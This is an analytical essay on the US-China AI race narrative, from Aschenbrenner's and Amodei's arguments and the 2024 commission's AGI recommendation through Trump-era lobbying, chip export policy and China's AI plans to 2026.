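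Altman's article was vaguer than Aschenbrenner's essay about what the winner would gain. He called AI "as momentous as electricity or the internet", neither of which had a single winner. But he tied safety to winning, arguing that people could not get the most from AI while keeping its risks low unless "the democratic vision for AI prevails". The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, published the same day, agreed with him about cybersecurity and export controls but said these measures were not enough and that Congress should require AI to be safe.

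Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026. He recommended an "entente", in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes the two kinds of leverage he wanted the group to have: "robust military superiority" and the offer of a share in AI's benefits to countries that supported the group's "strategy to promote democracy".

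Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a phrase that *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes in its critique of the case for racing. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the democracies without a serious military rival. Transformer interprets the plan as telling authoritarian countries to become democracies or face a superior army, which goes further than the words quoted above. Even the milder version would alarm the Chinese Communist Party, because promoting democracy threatens its rule. Aschenbrenner's plan relied on convincing the party that a victorious America would leave it alone.

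### What Biden's officials believed

Transformer reports that three ideas became popular among Washington policymakers after ChatGPT's release: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. According to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with President Biden's senior staff had "come back to China", and that officials had calculated each move to keep China from reaching AGI first.

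The anonymous quotations show how much officials cared about beating China in AI, but not that they expected a decisive strategic advantage. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the case for racing to superintelligence was gaining influence but had not yet significantly changed US military or industrial policy. They thought most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a crash programme.

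Transformer names several people and groups who appear to have shaped the administration's thinking, including Eric Schmidt and the think tank he backed, the Special Competitive Studies Project; the research centres CSET and RAND; and Amodei. Amodei, the only one then running an AI laboratory, credited the entente idea to a RAND draft, so in this case an executive was spreading a policy researcher's idea. Transformer doesn't identify a memo or meeting in which an executive changed an official's mind, and officials could see for themselves how quickly the models were improving.

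### The commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a Pentagon priority rating that would move their equipment orders ahead of others. All 12 members approved the report, but it contained 32 recommendations and ran to hundreds of pages, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each member felt about AGI.

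The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive field that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This left the programme's goal unclear, because a system that only equalled humans would meet the first half of the definition but not the second.

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's report contains little to support that claim. In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the commission found that China was making rapid advances in AI and applying it to unmanned weapons, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare". It also found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power and, with its allies, in advanced chips. The chapter's findings on AI don't mention a Chinese AGI programme. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful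 of times, always in recommending that the United States build it.

The commission also received classified briefings, so it may have known more than it published. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, did not claim to be relying on secret evidence. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he explained that he had told his colleagues to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought.

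Preparing for surprises is a normal part of defence planning, and intelligence agencies do miss things. But Kuiken's argument could be made about any technology and any rival, and Chinese officials could use it to justify their own programme. Intelligence agencies had found no evidence of the Chinese AGI project that Altman described in 2017. In 2024 the commission recommended that the US start an AGI project, without publishing any evidence that China had one.

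The commission had several connections to the technology industry. Helberg was a senior adviser to Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive. He co-chaired the February 2024 hearing on which the chapter drew, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, and gave an opening statement there. The 59 witnesses at that year's six hearings included people from the private sector. Others were researchers, including one from CSET who testified about investment, regulation and the main institutions in Chinese AI.

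The commission's recommendation cites no executive. Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", and American AI companies were the most vocal about pursuing it. The commission probably took its goal from them, because its published findings on China could not have suggested it. Aschenbrenner's essay, published five months before the recommendation, might also have been a source. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the essay as reportedly influential in US policy circles, but no published document links it to the commission.

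When Axios asked whether humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. This safer-hands argument assumes that whichever government builds AGI will be able to control it. The commission can only advise, and Axios reported in February 2025 that Congress was mostly occupied with the budget.

### Why a cautious government might race

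Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, illustrate the safer-hands argument with numbers. In their example, Washington thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either catastrophe or Chinese domination. If Washington considers those outcomes equally bad, building the system halves its risk.

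Supporters can also argue that slowing down might do little for safety. Safety researchers may need powerful models to study, as Anthropic argued in 2023, and those models might also help with the research. In that case, slowing down would delay safety work as well as any cures and economic growth that AGI would bring.

The example favors racing because 10% is less than 20%, but racing can change both numbers. Suppose haste raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 15%, and a frightened rival has a 10% chance of attacking first. The United States then has a 76.5% chance (0.9 × 0.85) of avoiding both disasters, so its total risk is 23.5%, higher than the 20% it faced by holding back. If an agreement with inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 8%, holding back would be safer even by Washington's original estimate. These figures are invented, like those in the example,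 but they illustrate why the two sides need to argue about how much danger haste adds and whether China's choice depends on America's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that haste adds a lot to the risk of catastrophe. Technical work on controlling AI addresses only one of the catastrophes they consider. It won't stop a government from using obedient AI to seize power, or a rival from going to war to prevent that. Those dangers call for laws and negotiations, which take time however good the models are. Many safety methods also work by revealing that a model is dangerous, which helps only if the developer can then stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

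*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that if the United States lowers its safety standards to adopt AI faster, it may put unreliable systems into its armed forces and infrastructure, where adversaries can exploit their faults. This objection doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent.

### Why a rival might attack

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, even over a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and ask what China or Russia would do if they believed it too. Nuclear weapons protect a country because an attacker expects retaliation. A superintelligence that could disable those weapons would remove that protection, so the country's government would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. The government could sabotage the software, cut the power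 supply or bomb the data centres.

Whether a rival would strike the American project can depend on how harmful it thinks being dominated would be, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the rival gives the project a 60% chance of success and rates the harm of being dominated at 100. A limited strike would stop the project 70% of the time, and retaliation would do the rival 30 units of harm whether or not the strike worked. The rival's expected loss is 60 if it waits and 48 if it strikes (30 from retaliation, plus 18 for the chance that the strike fails and the project succeeds), so it strikes. If it rated the harm of losing the race at only 50, its expected loss would be 30 from waiting and 39 from striking, so it would wait.

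Talk about AGI can therefore affect the risk of war as well as the speed of development. Katzke and Futerman observe that a Chinese official who read Amodei's "eternal 1991" would have clear reason to worry. In the calculation, such language moves the rival's estimate towards 100, while a believable promise of restraint moves it towards 50.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a country might race to superintelligence without provoking an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The country might hide the project, although the electricity, chips and researchers involved would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, which would mean a very close race with no time for safety. If rivals can steal the research by spying, the country loses its lead,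 and if they can't, they have more reason to use force.

Real leaders might be more cautious than this reasoning implies. An attack on American soil could start a nuclear war, which would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, though a strike on a data centre would not need them. Katzke and Futerman cite as evidence a war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly went to war, but the players were not risking their own cities.

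Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially, and he proposed the offer to China partly to prevent a last desperate attack. But the United States would make the offer only when China knew it was losing, which is when an attack would be most tempting. China would also have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce once the United States had its decisive advantage.

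### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this threat of attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, Schmidt had run Google, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI. Their paper, "Superintelligence Strategy", argued that no major power would let another build superintelligence. Any country that tried would face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. If every government understood this, it argued, none would try. The paper called this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

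The three authors shared Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence could bring domination, but concluded that racing for it was a mistake, which shows that this belief does not always lead to a call for speed. Wang's position was more mixed. According to Transformer, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang could have held both views if he wanted the United States to lead in military and commercial AI without building superintelligence.

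Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the arrangement would last. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a project that needs an enormous data centre today may later fit into several small ones that are hard to find. If laboratories learn to resist cyberattacks, missiles will be the only threat left, and a government could fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report. Deterrence also requires every government to believe already that its rivals would attack. Still, they don't rule out deterrence, which they think might buy time for safety research.

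### What would winning achieve?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks supporters of racing what they would do with a lead. In Gwern's scenario, the United States reaches AGI a year before China. China then knows that AGI is possible, has clues about how to build it, and declares an emergency to catch up. The United States could try to wreck the Chinese programme by hacking or bombing it, or it could share the technology. If it does neither, it has a year of rapid growth and then faces a rival with its own AGI.

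Gwern compares this with the original Manhattan Project. The United States began it to beat Hitler to the bomb and carried on after it became clear that Germany had no serious programme. It got the bomb first, but the Soviet Union soon wanted one too, and the Americans had no acceptable plan to stop the Soviets from getting it.

Aschenbrenner planned to offer China a deal. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a harsher possibility, in which a country whose AI had taken over AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, use it to interfere with rivals' AI projects, and then build a decisive military advantage. This would answer Gwern's objection, but it is close to the hacking and bombing that he wants supporters to defend openly. If a president will not order such attacks, a year's lead may be worth far less than promised in the speeches.

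The lead may also be too small to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country with very advanced AI might have no great advantage over a rival one generation behind, even if it could easily defeat a country with today's AI. To dominate, it might have to get many generations ahead even as rivals copied or stole its models. If AI improved itself so fast that a huge gap opened within months, people would be more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country would win.

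Katzke and Futerman also warn that winning the race on democracy's behalf could endanger democracy at home, because a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat domestic opposition. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, could stage a coup, and citizens would have to trust them not to. Aschenbrenner hoped that the American constitution would restrain them, but a project run quickly and in secret would give Congress and the courts little chance to intervene.

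### Can the two countries trust each other?

The two critiques also differ from the arguments for racing on what kind of game the countries are playing. The table shows one country's payoffs in each version of the game. Within a row, the order of the numbers matters much more than their exact values.

| Version of the game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
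| Case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Their revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a lower value to a two-sided race because it is dangerous, and to racing alone because it might not lead to domination. With these values, racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid that conclusion only by also claiming that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race, and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

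Katzke and Futerman think that winning alone would be almost as bad as a two-sided race, because the winner would still risk war, losing control of the system and losing its democracy. In this game, which they call a trust dilemma, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. A country that thinks a lone winner would do better than two countries that both hold back is playing the first game, and restraint won't be attractive to it however much it trusts its rival.

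Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to provide the necessary trust because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. That seems optimistic, since the companies closest to building such a system sell earlier versions of it to offices and programmers, and can use the same kinds of chips and data centres for both. Inspectors would have to measure how much computing power went into training each model, or test what it could do, and both governments would have to let them into their most valuable companies.

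## The race with China in US policy and company lobbying, 2025 to mid-2026

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner and others argued that the US should race China to build AGI, because whoever built it first could dominate the world. Donald Trump's administration, which took office in January 2025, also promised to win an AI race with China, but some officials in charge of its AI policy did not believe that AGI was near. Companies presented whatever policies they wanted from Washington as the way to win the race, even when they wanted opposite policies.

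### The first weeks of 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran an advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president to win "the AI War". Transformer reports that a QR code under the slogan led to a letter about China's progress, with a five-point plan for beating China. Wang had little need for an advertisement to reach the White House, because Trump had already chosen Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale, to run its science office. The advertisement shows what Wang wanted people to think, but it is weak evidence that he changed anyone's mind.

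Also on 21 January, Sam Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Trump named China as a competitor and said he wanted to keep the technology in the United States. The money was private and construction had already begun at the first site in Texas, so Trump's support may have helped the project but did not create it.

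On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests, cost far less to use, and was free to download. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said President Biden's 2023 order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies". He argued that R1 showed "that the race was very competitive", and that Trump had therefore been right to cancel the order. But Trump had promised during the campaign to cancel it and did so the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision Trump had already made.

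Both supporters and critics of chip export controls also cited R1. At a debate that IT Brief covered, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund defended the controls by quoting DeepSeek's chief executive, who had complained that money was never his problem but bans on advanced chips were. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. R1 doesn't settle the question, because DeepSeek trained R1's base model on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

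R1 probably did more than any American speech to convince Washington that China was close behind, because officials and engineers could try it themselves.

### OpenAI's requests

In March 2025 companies sent the White House their suggestions for an AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's description of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's document and found that every proposal invoked the country. OpenAI wanted faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and freedom to train its models on copyrighted material.

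The copyright request had the weakest connection to China. *The New York Times* had been suing OpenAI for copyright infringement since December 2023, so the company would have wanted protection even if China had no AI industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, notes that OpenAI presented wider rights to use copyrighted material as a matter of national security. It also reports that OpenAI had threatened to move its business abroad if the American government did not support it enough, a threat that is hard to reconcile with a patriotic duty to help America win.

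According to AI Now, from the mid-2010s companies cited the race with China mainly to oppose regulation, for example when Congress considered a data protection law and, in 2022, a package of antitrust reforms. By 2025 they were also citing it to seek government investment, subsidies and quicker permits. AI Now dates this change to the Biden administration, which planned to remove obstacles to new data centres but attached conditions, such as clean energy and security measures, that Trump later dropped.

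### What Altman asked the Senate for

Altman testified in the Senate in May 2023 and again in May 2025. At the first hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), he proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he also called government intervention "critical", wanted companies to test models before releasing them, and said that "to be effective we do need something global".

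At the second hearing, "Winning the AI Race", Altman appeared with executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes a "notable shift in posture" by Altman and others, who now urged senators to leave the industry alone. Altman said making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to a summary that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

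Senator Maria Cantwell then asked the four witnesses whether they needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, to help develop standards. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). The other three said yes. All four companies would presumably have gained from beating China, so the race alone doesn't explain why only Altman thought the agency's help unnecessary.

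Mowshowitz asked whether Altman's answer meant that OpenAI planned to release models without vetting them. Altman may have been objecting to government approval rather than testing, which OpenAI already did. Even so, he had reversed his position, because the licensing he had earlier supported is a form of government approval.

Fear of China cannot be the whole reason for Altman's change of position. He had reportedly warned officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017, yet six years later he still asked Congress for licences. By 2025 OpenAI was a much bigger business, DeepSeek had produced a serious competitor, and Trump, who disliked AI regulation, had replaced Biden, who had ordered some. The senators had changed as well. Goldman describes them as "largely friendly and deferential" in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (2025). Ted Cruz, the committee's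 chairman, had said beforehand that he wanted to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain and unleash American dominance", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Altman was giving Cruz an argument for something he already wanted. The hearing is therefore weak evidence that executives pushed the government into a race, and Altman may equally have been adjusting to the government.

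### "Winning the Race" and the states

The White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. CKGSB's *The digital race* quotes the plan's stated goal as "unquestioned and unchallenged" global technological dominance. According to Transformer, the plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of data centres, pressure on states not to regulate AI, and more government buying of AI, especially by the Pentagon.

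Much of this matched OpenAI's requests, but a Republican administration might well have favoured deregulation, construction and military spending anyway. The plan left copyright law alone, although Trump spoke sympathetically about the companies' position when he launched it. So the industry did best where its requests agreed with what the administration already believed.

The industry also had direct ways to influence the administration. Sacks had invested in AI companies, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Altman, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Jacob Helberg, who had told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, became an under secretary of state. Because the companies could also make their case to officials in private, it is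 difficult to tell how much their public talk about a race influenced policy.

Military contracts tied the companies closer to the government. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats as a sign of the government's interest in military AI. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025.

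Fights over state laws are a better test of whether race framing affects policy, because companies used it openly and legislators then voted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 he signed a weaker AI safety law.

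In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that supporters said America would lose the AI race to China without it. That argument was not enough to save the ban in the Republican-controlled Senate, which removed it by 99 votes to 1. Some senators cared more about protecting children online, or about their own states' power to make laws.

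Trump tried again in December with an executive order against state AI laws. It said that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted by the Prindle Institute (2026). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had meanwhile launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It gave companies that had lost the Senate vote a way to try to influence who was elected there, and it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

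### Would fewer rules help America win?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats winning as a serious goal and examines whether scrapping safety rules would achieve it. Its author, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. He says this belief assumes that a country can keep its lead, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that the extra speed would add more to national security than the rules would.

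Abiri rejects all three. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which suggests that leads don't last. He argues that clear rules can speed companies up by removing uncertainty about what the law allows. He also argues that badly protected American models would give hostile countries tools for cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody could control.

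A small gap can support either side, however. Suppose American companies are three months ahead and a new testing rule delays each model by a month. If Chinese companies progress mainly by copying American models after release, the rule delays them too, and the lead stays at three months. If they progress independently, the lead shrinks to two. Anyone who thinks the two countries are almost level and that China is advancing independently will see even a month's delay as a large loss.

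Abiri's evidence about the cost of rules comes largely from environmental regulation, where one review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI rules works better for commercial competition than for military competition. A car maker must meet American standards to sell in America, wherever its factories are. An American testing rule could likewise cover a Chinese chatbot sold in the United States, but not a model built for the Chinese army.

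It is also unclear how many politicians hold the belief that Abiri attacks. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". A government could make this economic argument even if it had no rival, though Vance also spoke of authoritarian governments misusing AI.

### "When the Chips are Down"

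*When the Chips are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces who promoted the race with China and why. Liu's article for Transformer draws heavily on this research. It covers 2017 to 2025 and compares speeches, hearings, industry papers and advertisements with the policies that companies wanted and the contracts they won.

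The history includes two groups with different ideas about what winning meant. The first, the circle around Eric Schmidt, CSET, RAND and Dario Amodei, had influenced Biden's officials and wanted to deny China the chips to build AGI. The second had more influence under Trump and included Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir, Scale AI and associates of Peter Thiel. It wanted fewer rules and more contracts, and cared more about American companies' share of the world market than about who reached AGI first.

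This kind of history can show that people who promoted the race stood to gain from it, but not that officials would have acted differently without them. The researchers chose cases in which companies mentioned China. A different selection might have included requests that mentioned China and still failed, such as the one for a ban on state laws.

Some of the paper's funding and connections link it to the people it criticises. Hashim edits Transformer, and Liu was a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center. It has funded CSET and RAND, gave $30 million to OpenAI years ago, and has close links with Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. These ties make Liu's criticism of the first group more believable, though she had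 less to lose by criticising the second.

Before this research, Ó hÉigeartaigh had already written that the US–China race for global dominance was largely "a fiction" that benefits many of the people who promote it (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He accepted that there was a race to AGI, but said it was mostly American companies racing "against each other".

### Winning by selling chips, or by withholding them

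Nvidia and Anthropic both told Washington that they wanted America to win, but they took opposite positions on chip exports. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, and Amodei warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it got "powerful AI first". Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world".

Each company's position suited its business. Nvidia sells chips, and it took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock when the government began requiring a licence for H20 chip sales to China in April 2025, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic buys computing power and sells models, so the controls did it little harm and held back possible competitors. But Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, belonged to a trade association that opposed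 tighter controls, so even companies with a financial interest in Anthropic did not all agree. Amodei's position also followed from what he had written about AGI in 2024, which makes it hard to separate his beliefs from his company's interests.

Sacks supported Nvidia's side. He said America would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By "technology stack" he meant chips, software and models together. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He and Sacks showed that officials could pursue an AI race without expecting AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage.

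The Trump administration treated China as a customer for American chips as well as a rival. In May 2025 it announced plans to withdraw Biden's last major chip rule, which would have limited sales to most of the world. UTS (2025), an Australian university, noted that Washington moved against the use of Huawei's AI chips worldwide that same month, while Trump signed deals to supply American chips to Gulf states. Nvidia resumed H20 sales to China that summer, and in December Trump agreed to let it sell the more powerful H200 there.

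Export restrictions also reached a company that had favoured them. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls, which it later removed. According to NCUSCR, an American organisation that promotes exchanges with China, this was the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself as a controlled item. Anthropic had spent years telling officials that the most advanced AI was too strategically important to let China have it. Officials who believed this had a reason to restrict Anthropic's products as well as Nvidia's.

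### AGI or ordinary rivalry?

Most of the policies that companies defended by citing China would have made sense to some officials even if nobody had talked about AGI. The table compares the reasons for these policies.

| Policy | Reason without AGI | What belief in imminent AGI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer safety rules | Lower costs for American companies | A few months might decide who wins |
| More data centres | Demand for AI products | More computing might produce AGI sooner |
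| Military purchases | Better intelligence and weapons | Urgency, if AGI will transform warfare |
| Withholding chips from China | Slows Chinese weapons and surveillance | Prevents a Chinese decisive advantage |
| Selling chips to China | Revenue, and Chinese dependence on American suppliers | A strong reason not to sell |

Chip sales are the only clear test of whether US policy was driven by fear of a Chinese AGI or by a desire for ordinary commercial and technological leadership. Someone who expects AGI within a few years, and expects its first owner to dominate, should not sell China the hardware to build it. The Trump administration tightened restrictions on chip sales to China in April 2025, then loosened them twice within the year. The loosening is hard to explain if officials were acting on fear of a Chinese AGI, and easier to explain if they wanted ordinary leadership.

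The case that AGI talk influenced policy is stronger for the Biden administration. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the China analyst Paul Triolo writes that officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI in general, then focused on the possibility that China, as an authoritarian state, might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". He says this concern contributed to the October 2022 chip controls. Transformer dates the worry later, but a few officials may have held it before their colleagues did. The controls also had a military justification that did not depend on AGI.

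*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (2025), a literature review by He and Heeks, also gives national security the larger role. It traces the narrative largely to officials and policy experts who saw AI as a security matter because it has both civilian and military uses. Some critics cited in the review said that the narrative exaggerated China's abilities and served technology companies and defence contractors. Both explanations can be true, since contractors can profit from security fears that officials already have.

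Supporters of competition with China can make their case without invoking AGI. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) writes that Washington is right to think about military and economic advantage, because advanced AI will affect everything from weapons to medicine. He finds that American leaders agree the race is important but disagree about how to make the technology serve American values. If he is right, executives had more room to influence how the government competed with China than whether it competed at all.

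Describing AI as a race with China made cooperation harder to defend in public. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at an event in the Capitol and called for countries to work together on AI regulation. The head of the American Edge Project, a campaign group funded by Meta, accused American lawmakers who wanted more regulation of "walking right into" Chinese propaganda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Within days *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the US and China were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

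## What China said and did about AGI, 2017 to August 2026

In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", and by 2024 a US commissioner was publicly saying that China was racing towards AGI. Such claims could be accurate, or they could be wrong at first and come true if Chinese leaders heard them and responded. China's national plans mostly concern using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and they rarely mention AGI, though some Chinese companies and city governments openly pursue it.

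### What the Chinese term means

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Tongyong* means "serving many purposes", so the phrase can mean either AI that matches people at most mental work or AI that can do many jobs instead of one. A chatbot that translates, writes code and answers legal questions already fits the second meaning. Johanna Costigan, who writes about Chinese technology, explains in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, that the Chinese term refers to the tool's uses, while American definitions usually compare the system with a human mind.

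The ambiguity appears even in China's first national AI plan. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed "general" AI models and theory among its research aims. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats this as an early commitment to AGI, but a participant in the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* cited an article arguing that the State Council meant only general-purpose AI.

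The plan's main targets don't show whether China was seeking AGI, because it could meet all of them without building it. *National New Generation AI Plan* summarises the targets as keeping pace with competitors by 2020, leading the world in some fields by 2025 and becoming the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. The 2030 goal means overtaking the United States.

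### The AI+ Initiative

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued its "AI+" Initiative, a ten-year policy for spreading AI through the economy. The policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its numerical targets are for the use of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users), which are meant to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and its examples include farm robots, medical diagnosis, care for the elderly and disaster warnings.

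But the State Council also addressed frontier research. It wanted new model designs, better AI chips and faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a laboratory would need to train the most advanced models. A government might want these to build AGI or to improve today's products.

The National Development and Reform Commission, which runs China's economic planning, coordinates AI+. In the *People's Daily* it compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer. The comparison is weak evidence that Beijing doesn't expect AI to have a single winner, because Altman made a similar one in 2024 while arguing that democracies had to prevail.

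### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, sets priorities up to 2030. In one sentence of the plan, the government encourages work on agents, robots and models that handle several kinds of data, and encourages "exploring" paths to *tongyong* AI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reproduces that sentence in Chinese. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), no national policy document of comparable importance had mentioned AGI before.

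The LessWrong participants disagreed about how much this mattered. One complained that the planners had given less than half a sentence of a 140-page document to the most important invention in history, and probably didn't understand it. Another replied that provincial leaders' chances of promotion usually depend on the priorities in a five-year plan, so even a short mention could attract money. Costigan noticed that AGI was missing from the government's 2026 work report, which covers a single year, and inferred that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal.

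AI in general received far more attention. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the planners were mainly concerned with spreading AI across the economy and did not limit themselves to frontier research.

China's planners promised "unconventional measures" for some technologies, which Euclera's English translation lists as integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the next section, on frontier science, along with quantum computing, nuclear fusion and polar exploration. That section also includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", last in a list of brain science projects. If the government had expected the first AGI to decide the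 world's future, it would probably have put AGI among the emergency priorities, as it did with chips.

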